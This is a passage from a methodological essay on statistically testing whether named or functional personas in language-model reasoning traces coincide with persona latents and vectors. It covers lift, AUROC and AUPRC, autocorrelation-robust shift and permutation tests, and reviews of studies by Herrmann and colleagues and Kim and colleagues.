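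Matryoshka training doesn't prevent latents from responding to words. Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were trained this way, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), and Ma and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of the reasoning latents in them responded to inserted tokens. They used the sparsest version, with a target of about 10 to 20 active latents per token, and versions that allow up to 150 might do better. But the DeepSeek SAE has 86 active latents per token, and most of its candidate latents also responded to inserted words.

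## Testing whether mentions and activations coincide

Once a latent or persona vector has passed these checks, a researcher has two series for every trace. One marks the sentences that contain an adopted mention of the persona, and the other gives the average persona signal in each sentence. The two will sometimes overlap by accident, so the researcher has to show that they overlap more often than they would by chance. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how much overlap to expect by chance.

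### Counting the overlap

The number of coincidences depends on the window, the stretch of text within which a mention and a high signal are treated as coinciding. A single sentence is a sensible default for context latents. A wider window includes more real coincidences but also more accidental ones, so stretches without a mention should be measured with the same window width for comparison. As with the layer, the researcher should choose the width before comparing anything.

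Quoted and rejected mentions are best left out of the count. They contain the same words as adopted mentions, so counting them together would make the comparison less clear.

In this invented example, a researcher has 500 traces of 40 sentences each, or 20,000 sentences, and one villain latent:

| | High signal | Low signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No mention | 920 | 18,880 | 19,800 |
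| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The signal is high in 80 of the 200 sentences with a mention, so P(active | mention) is 0.40. Those 80 are among the 1,000 high-signal sentences, so P(mention | active) is 0.08. A search for villain words would therefore miss 92 percent of the high-signal sentences.

Neither number shows an association without a baseline. The signal is high in 5 percent of all sentences, so if it were unrelated to mentions, about 10 of the 200 mentions would have a high signal. The actual number is eight times as large. This ratio is the lift:

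lift = P(active | mention) / P(active) = 0.40 / 0.05 = 8

The odds ratio and phi are common alternatives. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts (80, 120, 920 and 18,880), then

odds ratio = *ad* / *bc* = 13.7

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] = 0.16

The odds ratio divides the odds of a high signal in sentences with a mention (80 to 120) by the odds in sentences without one (920 to 18,880). Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. It can't reach 1 here because there are five times as many high-signal sentences as sentences with a mention. Even if all 200 sentences with a mention had a high signal, phi would be only 0.44, so the observed 0.16 is less weak than it looks beside a lift of 8. Lift also has a maximum, which is 20 in this example and falls as high signals become more common. Publishing the four counts lets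 readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Rare mentions and raw accuracy

Raw accuracy, the share of sentences classified correctly, is misleading for events this rare. A program that predicts a mention wherever the latent's signal is high correctly classifies 80 mentions and 18,880 other sentences, so its accuracy is 94.8 percent. A program that never predicts a mention has a higher accuracy, 99 percent, even though the latent has a lift of 8.

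AUROC avoids this problem and needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for persona vectors. Here it compares the signal in a randomly chosen sentence that mentions the persona with the signal in a randomly chosen sentence that doesn't.

However, a signal can have a high AUROC and still give mostly false alarms. If a threshold catches 80 percent of the mentions and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other sentences, it flags 160 mentions and 1,980 other sentences, so only about 7 percent of the flags are correct. AUPRC is therefore worth reporting as well. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of mentions caught. In this example, a signal that does no better than chance scores about 0.01, because 1 percent of sentences contain a mention.

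Jeong and colleagues labelled the reasoning steps in Qwen3-8B's traces by type. When they predicted a step's type from its position in the trace alone, the AUROC was fairly good at 0.72, but the AUPRC was 0.28. Using the model's activations instead raised the AUPRC to 0.74.

### Links between traces and links between moments

Now suppose that all 200 mentions and 800 of the 1,000 high-signal sentences come from 50 traces in which the model is role-playing. The table for all 20,000 sentences stays the same, but it divides like this:

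| | Both | Mention only | High signal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 role-play traces | 80 | 120 | 720 | 1,080 |
| 450 other traces | 0 | 0 | 200 | 17,800 |

Within the role-play traces, the signal is high in 40 percent of sentences whether or not they contain a mention. We would expect 200 × 800 / 2,000 = 80 sentences to have both a mention and a high signal by chance, and 80 do, so the lift is 1. The overall lift of 8 arises only because role-play traces have more mentions and more high-signal sentences than other traces. A mention therefore helps to predict which traces will often have a high signal, but not which sentences in them will.

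Mixing prompts that name a persona with ordinary prompts can cause this. So can differences between traces from a single prompt, since a model may slip into a role in one sample and not in the next. The remedy is to calculate the chance overlap separately for each trace and add up the results:

expected overlap = Σ *mᵢaᵢ* / *nᵢ*

Here trace *i* has *nᵢ* sentences, *mᵢ* of them with a mention and *aᵢ* with a high signal. If each of the 50 role-play traces has 40 sentences, with 4 mentions and 16 high-signal sentences, the overlap expected by chance is 4 × 16 / 40 = 1.6 sentences per trace, or 80 in all. The other 450 traces add nothing because they contain no mentions. An observed overlap of 160 would give a within-trace lift of 2. For a signal without a threshold, the equivalent is an AUROC that compares each mention only with other sentences from the same trace.

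A within-trace comparison can detect a link between mentions and the signal only if the signal varies within the trace. If the model adopts the villain persona in the first sentence and stays in character, the signal may be high in all 40 sentences. Mentions placed at random would then always coincide with a high signal too, so the lift is 1 even if the actual mentions accurately describe the state of the network. A within-trace lift of 1 therefore doesn't show that the mentions are unrelated to that state.

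For a persona that lasts the whole trace, comparing traces from the same prompt is more informative. Sampling one prompt many times should give some traces that mention the villain and some that don't. If the signal is higher in the traces with mentions, differences between prompts can't be the reason. The averages should leave out the sentences that contain mentions, because the latent's response to those words could produce the difference.

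### Why ordinary significance tests fail

A chi-squared test, the usual test for a two-by-two table, gives a statistic of 521 for the invented data, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The statistic is the same when the whole association comes from the 50 role-play traces. Running the test on a single trace would remove differences between traces, but the test would still be unreliable because it treats sentences as independent.

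Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Firing rates and prices both drift slowly, and two slowly changing series often rise and fall together by chance. Persona signals can also change slowly. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that SAE latents stay active over runs of tokens, which get longer in deeper layers. Mentions probably cluster too, since a model that has just named a character is likely to name it again.

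*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) shows how badly this affects two-by-two tables. Harris simulated pairs of unrelated yes-or-no series, each with 300 steps and a 10 percent chance at every step of switching to a random state. Fisher's exact test, another standard test for such tables, usually found a significant association. By a common approximation, 300 steps of these series provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) describes the same loss of information in brain scans.

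Testing on held-out data may not reveal that a correlation is spurious. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Harris predicted simulated behaviour from unrelated neural activity, training on some blocks of consecutive trials and testing on others from the same session. The predictions beat the baseline in 54 percent of simulations for one kind of behaviour and 92 percent for another. A researcher who trains a classifier to predict persona mentions from activations should therefore hold out whole traces rather than some of the sentences in each trace.

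### Shifting one series along the other

Another approach is to keep both series intact but shift one of them by a few sentences. If mentions and high signals really coincide, they should overlap more in the original alignment than after the shift. Shuffling individual sentences is not a substitute. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that shuffling breaks up the runs in a series, which tends to make chance correlations too small and false positives too common.

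The simplest shift moves every label *k* sentences later and wraps labels that pass the end back to the beginning. *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making* did this with recordings from the mouse gustatory cortex, shifting each neuron's activity by a random amount within each trial. Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, extended the method to many sessions by shifting each session's labels by its own random amount and pooling the sessions. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Their design would suit a collection of traces.

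Murray and colleagues describe the single-session version as valid, but other evidence suggests it isn't always. In Harris's simulations, wrapped shifts produced many more false positives than shifts without wrapping. Yuan and Shou also found that wrapped shifts exceeded the intended 5 percent false-positive rate in some of their simulated systems. The problem is that wrapping joins the end of the series to its beginning, which in a reasoning trace would put the last check of the answer next to the first restatement of the question.

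Harris's shift test avoids the join. The researcher trims *N* steps from each end of one series and slides the other series past it, from *N* steps early to *N* steps late. Let *m* be the number of alignments, including the original, in which the association is at least as strong as in the original. If the series are independent and the sliding one is stationary (explained below), then

P(*m* ≤ *M*) ≤ *M* / (*N* + 1)

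With *N* = 19 there are 39 alignments, and the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the original alignment has a stronger association than the other 38. Harris measured association by the logarithm of the odds ratio, after adding 0.1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The test found a link in 10 of 1,000 pairs of unrelated series and in 869 of 1,000 pairs of related ones.

Yuan and Shou independently proved that an equivalent test is valid. They also explained why the bound uses *N* + 1 instead of 2*N* + 1, the number of alignments. Neighbouring shifts are nearly identical, so they don't count as separate evidence, and dividing by 2*N* + 1 can double the false positive rate.

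Many reasoning traces are too short for this test. Trimming 19 sentences from each end of a 40-sentence trace leaves two, whereas Harris's 300-step series still had 262 steps. The test can also miss a real link when a persona lasts a long time. If a villain latent stays active for 50 sentences at a time, shifting it by 19 sentences barely changes its overlap with the mentions.

The guarantee also requires one series to be stationary, which means that its statistical properties don't change with position in the series. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that language-model activations are not stationary. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, increases steadily with position in the text. If a series has a fixed trend, Yuan and Shou recommend subtracting the trend, shifting what remains, and adding the trend back. A researcher could estimate the trend in a persona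 signal by averaging the signal at each position over many traces, provided the traces follow a similar course.

### Swapping traces

With enough traces from the same prompt, swapping whole series between traces is usually better. In this method, which neuroscientists call session permutation, the researcher pairs the mentions in one trace with the signal from another and checks whether they overlap less than when both come from the same trace. Session permutation gave the correct rate of false positives in Harris's simulations, and it doesn't require either series to be stationary. It needs at least five traces, which can be arranged in 120 ways.

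The most reliable method Harris tested was to generate one of the series at random, but this isn't possible for mentions that the model writes itself. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* made a similar distinction, using randomly generated sessions to test for responses to a stimulus whose side didn't depend on the animal's behaviour, and different comparisons for the animal's own choices and movements.

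If a researcher simply counts the overlap, swapping can detect both links between moments and links between traces. To concentrate on moments, the researcher can subtract the overlap expected by chance for each pair:

*V* = Σ (*oᵢ* − *mᵢaᵢ* / *n*)

Here *oᵢ* is the number of sentences in trace *i* that have both a mention and a high signal, and *n* is the common length of the traces. After a swap, *oᵢ* and *aᵢ* are computed from the partner trace's signal. If *K* of *R* random swaps give a *V* at least as large as the original, the *p*-value is (*K* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

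The traces have to be the same length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* used 1,000 random permutations and cut every session to the length of the shortest. Cutting reasoning traces this way could discard most of the text, so it makes sense to swap only among traces of similar length.

Swapping also helps control for position, because it compares each mention with a signal from the same place in another trace. This matters because personas can have typical positions. In the traces that Herrmann and colleagues studied, the interpreter persona dominated the opening and the arbiter persona dominated the end, in both the text labels and the activations. Suppose a villain signal is high in 30 percent of sentences in the first fifth of each trace and in 5 percent of later ones, which is 10 percent overall. If every mention comes in the first fifth, the lift will be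 3 even if the signal has no other connection with mentions.

A simpler way to control for position is to compare each mention only with sentences from the same fifth of other traces. Jeong and colleagues divided their traces into fifths and found that, within each fifth, activations still predicted the type of reasoning step with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97. Position therefore explained little of their result.

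### Random directions and unrelated latents

A villain latent can pass all of these tests without being specific to villains. A sentence where the model announces a character differs in many ways from a sentence of algebra, and many directions in the network may respond to these differences. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole calculation with random directions and with latents for unrelated topics.

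Each of these controls needs to be active about as often as the villain latent. A latent that is active in half of all sentences can't have a lift above 2, so exceeding its lift would be too easy. If the researcher tests 1,000 latents that are each active in about 5 percent of sentences, and 10 of them have a lift of at least 8, then the villain latent is unusual but not unique. It would be worth finding out what those ten track.

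Random controls can do surprisingly well. In a test by Herrmann and colleagues, persona vectors did not clearly outperform random vectors at predicting whether a model's answer was correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had partly frozen, random components. With five latents per classifier, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8 percent worse.

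Beating the controls does not establish what a latent does, according to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026). The study measured enrichment, which is the same quantity as lift, between SAE latents and the next token in small Pythia language models. None of the 16 controls, which included random directions and latents with scrambled coordinates, exceeded the pass threshold of 4. The study then took the most enriched latents and removed each one's contribution from the network. For 45 percent of them, this made the model worse at predicting that latent's token in particular, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents that were active about as often. High lift was therefore informative, but the intervention did not confirm the association for more than half of the enriched latents.

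The same study used separate data for choosing what a latent represents and for testing it. Separating the data is just as important when a researcher picks the persona latent with the highest lift out of thousands.

Testing many latents also produces false positives, about 50 for every 1,000 unrelated latents at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005 and requires about 20,000 swaps per latent. The shift test could reach that threshold only with series of about 40,000 steps. A less demanding method records the highest lift among all 1,000 latents after each swap and accepts only latents whose original lift exceeds 95 percent of those maxima.

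Researchers who want a list of promising latents can instead limit the share of false positives on the list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the latents but have no link of their own to the outcome. A latent is selected only if it outperforms its copy by a sufficient margin. Enkhbayar tested 512 latents for a link to sentiment and selected 129, with a target of at most 10 percent false selections on average. The guarantee depends on the copies having the right statistical distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which may be a poor fit for persona latents that are zero at most tokens.

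### How many traces to collect

The number of traces depends mainly on how many contain a mention. Suppose the researcher expects P(active | mention) to be about 0.40 and wants a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 percentage points either way. With independent mentions, the required number is

1.96² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.10² ≈ 92

Mentions in the same trace are not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of mentions per trace and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four mentions per trace and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the researcher needs about 230 mentions, from 58 traces.

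At o3-mini's rate of 3 to 8 percent, finding 58 traces with a mention would take about 725 to 1,930 traces. If only half of the traces with a mention contain an adopted one, both numbers double. The requirement applies to each persona and each group of prompts separately, so a study of three personas would need several thousand traces.

The researcher can calculate a confidence interval for the lift by resampling whole traces, a form of the bootstrap. In the invented example, this means drawing 500 traces at random with replacement, recalculating the lift, and repeating both steps perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Resampling individual sentences would make the interval too narrow. If there are several traces per prompt, the researcher should resample prompts along with all their traces. The Transmitter warns that the bootstrap looks simple but fails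 in some circumstances. Here, it will be unreliable if only a handful of traces contain mentions.

A researcher doesn't need to record activations for every trace. They could use all 50 traces with mentions and a random 50 of the 450 without, counting each trace in the random sample as nine. On average, this gives the same table as recording all 500 traces, with a fifth of the recordings, but the estimate of how often the signal is high without a mention is less precise.

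## What published comparisons of trace text and persona activations found

Two studies from 2026 come closest to comparing trace text with persona activations. In January, Kim and colleagues compared the variety of voices in reasoning traces with the variety of personality-related latents. In May, Herrmann and colleagues compared the role that each paragraph of a trace plays with the persona vectors active in that paragraph. Both studies concern implied roles, such as planning or checking, rather than named characters such as DAN. Most of the text they labelled would count as "functional role" in the scheme for persona mentions, so their results are only indirect evidence about what happens when a model writes that it is a villain.

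### Eight roles in four models

Herrmann and colleagues took their roles from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 description of mathematical problem solving as a series of episodes. The interpreter restates the question, the analyst looks for its structure, and the planner chooses an approach. The solver carries out the steps, the explorer tries other ideas, and the verifier checks the results. The monitor tracks progress and notices confusion, and the arbiter commits to an answer.

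The researchers built a persona vector for each role in four open-weight models. Three are reasoning models, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is an ordinary chat model included for contrast. Each model answered 2,660 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, including law and physics.

They split each trace into paragraphs at the blank lines and had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, assign one of the eight personas to each paragraph based on its text. They also projected every token's activations onto the eight persona vectors, whitened the scores and averaged them over each paragraph. Each paragraph therefore had one persona from its text and a ranking of all eight from its activations. The text and activations came from the same model and the same tokens, unlike the mentions and latents that Wang and colleagues reported.

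### Mean reciprocal rank

To compare the label with the ranking, Herrmann and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ₚ

Here *N* is the number of paragraphs, and *r*ₚ is the rank of paragraph *p*'s text label in that paragraph's activation ranking. Suppose three paragraphs have the text labels interpreter, solver and verifier, and these labels rank first, second and fourth in their respective paragraphs' activation rankings. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the MRR is 0.58. The MRR reaches its maximum of 1 when the text label ranks first in every paragraph.

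An MRR of 0.5 can result if the activations rank the text label second in every paragraph, or first in a third of the paragraphs and fourth in the rest, so it doesn't mean that the activations and the text agree half the time. Reporting the share of paragraphs in which the text label ranks first would also be useful.

A score also needs a baseline. If the ranking were random, the text label would be equally likely to take any of the eight places, and the expected MRR would be

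(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) / 8 = 0.34

The second baseline ranks the text labels from most to least common and uses that same ranking for every paragraph. This works well when a few labels dominate. For example, if the eight labels made up 35, 22, 15, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 percent of the paragraphs, this ranking would score 0.57 without using any activations.

### The scores

| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Random ranking | Frequency ranking | Activation ranking |
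|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 3.74 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 2.83 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 2.68 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 1.85 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The last three columns are MRR scores, and effective rank is explained below. The activations clearly beat a random ranking in the three reasoning models, but barely did in the chat model. They beat the frequency ranking in only two models, by just 0.01 in one of them, with no confidence interval. Herrmann and colleagues call the agreement weak overall. They suggest two explanations, which they present as untested. The skewed labels may have made the frequency ranking hard to beat, and a single label can't capture a paragraph that involves exploring, solving and checking at once.

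The frequency ranking is arguably too strict a test, because the whitened scores average zero for every persona and so the activation ranking can't favour the common ones. Activations unrelated to the text would score about 0.34 however skewed the labels were, so the 0.47 to 0.54 in the reasoning models suggests a real association, even in the model that scored below the frequency ranking. Combining the two rankings would be more informative, because it would show whether activations improve on a ranking based on frequency alone.

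The overall MRR also depends mostly on the common personas, so a signal that found every one of the rare villain paragraphs would barely change it. A researcher could instead compute the MRR separately for each persona and average the eight results. On this measure, the frequency ranking would score 0.34, the same as a random ranking, because it puts exactly one persona in each place.

The lack of a baseline for position is a more serious gap. The interpreter dominates the opening and the arbiter the end in both the text and the activations, so a ranking based only on a paragraph's position in the trace would probably beat the frequency ranking, and might beat the activations too. Until someone tests this, the association could just mean that text and activations both change in a regular way between the question and the answer. One possible test is to swap the activations between traces of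 similar length.

Errors in the text labels could have lowered the scores and may account for part of the mismatch. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check Llama's paragraph labels against human ones, and judges sometimes agree poorly with people on finer distinctions.

The choice of layer may also matter. The activations did better than the frequency ranking in the two models whose vectors came from layers inside the network (9 and 23), and worse in the two whose vectors came from the first and last layers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's near-random score would be expected from layer 0, but it is also the only model without reasoning training, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. Repeating the measurement at several layers of each model would separate the effect of layer from that of reasoning training, and would take fairly little work because the traces are saved.

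### Overlapping vectors and random directions

Eight persona vectors needn't measure eight different things. Herrmann and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the vectors cover by computing their effective rank:

effective rank = (Σ *σᵢ*²)² / Σ *σᵢ*⁴

Each *σᵢ*² measures how much of the vectors' total variation lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the variation is split equally among all eight directions, the effective rank is 8. If 70 percent lies along one direction and 15 percent along each of two others, the effective rank is 1.87, close to the value for the Nemotron model.

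The chat model's vectors had the highest effective rank, at only 3.74, but its activations matched the text worst, so distinct vectors do not guarantee a match. A low effective rank is still a problem because the ranking of eight personas then depends on small differences between similar vectors. Whitening magnifies these differences, and possibly noise too. Herrmann and colleagues note that the overlap between the vectors may come partly from their method, since they built all of them from one prompt template.

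The researchers next tested whether the persona scores predicted if the model's answer was correct. They summarised each response with 186 numbers, most of them the average score of one persona in one of 20 sections of the response, and used logistic regression to select the most useful ones. When they repeated the procedure with eight random directions, the persona vectors did not clearly do better. They attribute this to the low effective rank, since a few random directions can capture about as much general information about the activations as the persona vectors.

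This weakens any interpretation of the individual predictors. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high monitor score at the final token, which Herrmann and colleagues interpret as the model still checking its reasoning at the end. That is plausible, but they limited sequences to 3,072 tokens. A trace that reached the limit would stop mid-reasoning without giving an answer, which could produce the same pattern. Repeating the analysis without the unfinished traces would show which explanation is right.

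Finally, they steered the models. For each model, they took the five strongest predictors and added or subtracted the persona vector in the corresponding part of the response, on 504 new questions. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% | about +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | about +11 |
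| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | about −73 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | about +22 |

Herrmann and colleagues give no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. The large loss came in Phi-4-reasoning, the model whose activations best matched its text. A vector that tracks the text relatively well can therefore still be a poor way to control the model. The experiment measured only whether the answers were right, not whether steering toward the verifier produced more paragraphs that a reader would label as verification. In one example, the DeepSeek model stopped reasoning and committed to a solution after steering toward the arbiter, which is the expected effect.

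### Voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces

Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the roles in each trace instead of fixing them in advance. They collected traces on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four models without reasoning training. Gemini decided how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned every part of the text to one of them. It also described each perspective's expertise and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire on its behalf.

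In a chemistry trace by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini found five perspectives, including a "Critical Verifier" that scored low on agreeableness. It found seven in a trace about rewriting a sentence. Gemini supplied the names for these perspectives. R1's chemistry trace contains remarks such as "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", which a search for persona words would miss.

To test Gemini as a judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four. These figures are good, but the scoring matched the speakers Gemini identified to the real ones in whichever way gave the highest agreement, so with two speakers even a random division would get at least half the words right. Gemini's estimates of the number of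 speakers also had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers.

However, every debate had at least two participants, so the test doesn't measure how often Gemini would divide a single speaker into several. This is the more worrying error in a reasoning trace, which has no true number of speakers. Gemini doesn't always make this error. It found only one perspective in the sentence-rewriting trace by DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model as R1. Human monologues in which the speaker changes their mind would be a good test, because "wait, that's wrong" can be one person's self-correction or another person's objection.

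By Gemini's labels, the reasoning models' perspectives varied much more in agreeableness and neuroticism than the other models' did, and less in conscientiousness. A LessWrong essay, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, finds the evidence for multiple perspectives convincing but points out that the personality scores had less validation than the other measures. Kim and colleagues could check the expertise estimates against biographies that came with the debate transcripts, but the transcripts didn't include personality scores.

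### Counting latents in whole traces

In the first of two comparisons with activations, Kim and colleagues passed traces from DeepSeek-R1 and three of the other models through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its SAE latents at layer 16. R1's traces activated a wider range of personality and expertise latents than the other models' traces did. Kim and colleagues regard this as support for Gemini's labels.

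But the latents come from Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model that processed text written by R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Llama gets information about R1's internal state only through that text, so its latents are in effect a second automated reading of it, alongside Gemini's. Agreement between Gemini and Llama makes it more likely that the text is varied, but it can't show that R1 represented several personas while writing it.

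The second comparison took both text and activations from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. Kim and colleagues looked for latents associated with conversation in its layer-15 SAE, which has 32,768 latents. They selected latent 30939, which they describe as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. It is active on only about one token in 6,000, including words like "Oh!"

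They then steered the model with this latent on 1,024 problems from the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Steering toward the latent raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and steering away from it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Steering toward it also added about 2.2 question-and-answer exchanges and 1.2 changes of perspective per trace, after adjusting for trace length.

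In a control experiment, steering with 300 random conversational latents produced an average accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than steering with 300 random non-conversational ones. The large gain therefore came more from this particular latent than from conversational latents in general. In one example from the paper, the unsteered trace is short and formal and goes wrong, while the steered one opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", tries many combinations and often uses "wait". This example suggests that steering may have doubled the accuracy partly by switching the model into the long, exploratory style it had learned from R1.

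The steered traces also activated more kinds of latents. Kim and colleagues measured this in two ways. Coverage is the number of different personality or expertise latents that are active at least once in a trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is latent *i*'s share of the activity. Entropy is high when many latents are about equally active and low when a few account for nearly all of it. With steering, coverage rose by about 316 personality latents and 391 expertise latents, adjusted for trace length, and entropy also rose.

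The definition of these latents is very broad. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted them by their automatically generated descriptions and classified 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise, which together make up 64 percent of the dictionary. The expertise group includes latents for programming terms and financial concepts, so a trace that touches on more topics will score higher on expertise. One of the personality latents that became more active after steering responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. A trace full of "hmm" and "wait" might activate it because of those words alone, as Ma and colleagues found for many supposed reasoning latents.

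The steering itself could also have affected the count. If Kim and colleagues recorded the activations while adding the vector at layer 15, the vector may have directly activated other latents with similar directions. Running the finished traces through the model again without steering would remove this effect.

Coverage and entropy, like averages over a trace, don't record when latents are active. The result can therefore show that steered traces are more conversational and activate more kinds of latents, but not that a sceptical latent is active where the text is sceptical. Because steering caused both changes, they could occur together across conditions even if the voices and the latents were unrelated within each trace.

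The same tools would have allowed a closer comparison. Gemini can assign each part of the distilled model's trace to a perspective, and the SAE gives latent values at every token. A researcher could check whether latents for criticism are more active in the parts assigned to a disagreeable verifier than in the rest of the trace. This would test whether particular perspectives and activations coincide, instead of only comparing their diversity.

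### What the voices might be

The LessWrong essay gives three possible explanations for the results of Kim and colleagues. The models may have learned useful patterns of speech that only resemble a conversation. They may have internal representations of different reasoners that become active in turn. Or they may combine several strategies and hypotheses internally, and the resulting text happens to read like a discussion. The first explanation is close to the view that persona words are a learned style. In the third, the voices are a by-product of something that isn't a persona.

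Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their training experiments don't settle the question either. When they rewarded a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, only for correct answers and the right format, it began to write more conversational traces and to use "we". This suggests that conversational text either helps the model solve problems or accompanies something that does, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

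Their later essay discussing the study, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), goes further, claiming that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. The study itself attributes more than 20 percent of the advantage to conversational behaviour and social roles, while an abstract on Google's research site gives a figure of over 60 percent. Both figures concern labels on the text, not persona activations. The statistical method behind the 20 percent figure also assumes a causal order, so it can't establish one. The steering and training experiments provide better evidence that conversational features matter for accuracy, but they don't show that the model contains several personas.

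### The missing study of named personas

No published study seems to have matched the tokens that name a persona with a persona latent in the same reasoning model, although a limited search could have missed one. The nearest work lacks at least one part of the comparison:

| Work | Persona in the text | Persona in the activations | Same model? | Unit of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues | Eight functional roles | Eight persona vectors | Yes | Paragraph |
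| Kim and colleagues, traces from several models | Perspectives inferred by a judge | Personality and expertise latents | No | Whole trace |
| Kim and colleagues, steering | Conversational behaviours | Personality and expertise latents | Yes | Whole trace |
| Wang and colleagues | Named personas | Toxic persona latent | No | None |
| Beckmann and Butlin | A character called Aura | Assistant Axis | Yes | Conversation turn |

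Beckmann and Butlin studied a named character, Aura, in one model. They tracked her across the turns of a conversation but did not look for her name in a reasoning trace. Vetter and colleagues measured persona latents only in chat models.

Herrmann and colleagues' design would be the easiest of these to adapt, but their ranking always puts some persona first, even in a paragraph where none is active. This is reasonable for functional roles, since almost every paragraph of a solution serves some function. But a named persona such as a villain is absent from most traces, so a study of named personas needs a threshold for each persona and a label for paragraphs that contain none.

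We also can't predict from the results for functional roles what such a study would find. Solving and checking are closely related and their vectors overlap heavily, so a villain might be easier to distinguish from the default assistant than a solver is from a verifier. But a named persona could be harder to measure, because it may appear in only a few words of one trace in twenty, while functional roles occur in every trace and leave plenty of text.

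For one experiment, Kim and colleagues created 500 dialogues with explicit personas and trained small models on them. Each speaker has a written description, such as "Extrovert mathematician focused on arithmetic heuristics", and markers show who is speaking. The models learned to write the descriptions as well as the dialogue. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-3B models trained on dialogues reached about 38 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for those trained on monologues.

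Kim and colleagues used these models to study learning speed, but the models' traces would also suit a token-by-token comparison. Markers show exactly where each persona begins and ends, so no judge has to infer it. A researcher could build a vector for each described persona from separate answers and test whether activation along it is higher during that persona's lines than during the other speakers' lines. A positive result would show that the model can represent the speakers it names. It would be weaker evidence about spontaneous mentions like those in o3-mini's traces, because these models learned to write persona descriptions by imitation.

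## Testing which comes first and whether one causes the other

If a villain latent is active around adopted mentions far more often than chance, the persona may have been active before the model named it, or the name may have activated it. Timing can show whether part of the signal came before the name. To test whether one causes the other, a researcher has to change the words or the activations and let the model continue.

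### The positions that can show precedence

Let *m* be the position of the mention's first token. A high signal at *m* or later may be a response to the name, so only earlier positions can show that the signal came first.

The position just before the name, *m* − 1, is also a problem. The activation there sets the probabilities for the next token, so it may contain information about the name only because the model is about to produce it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) searched this position for "say X" features, which make a model more likely to write the word X. A "say DAN" feature would be active at *m* − 1 whether the model was adopting the persona or quoting the user.

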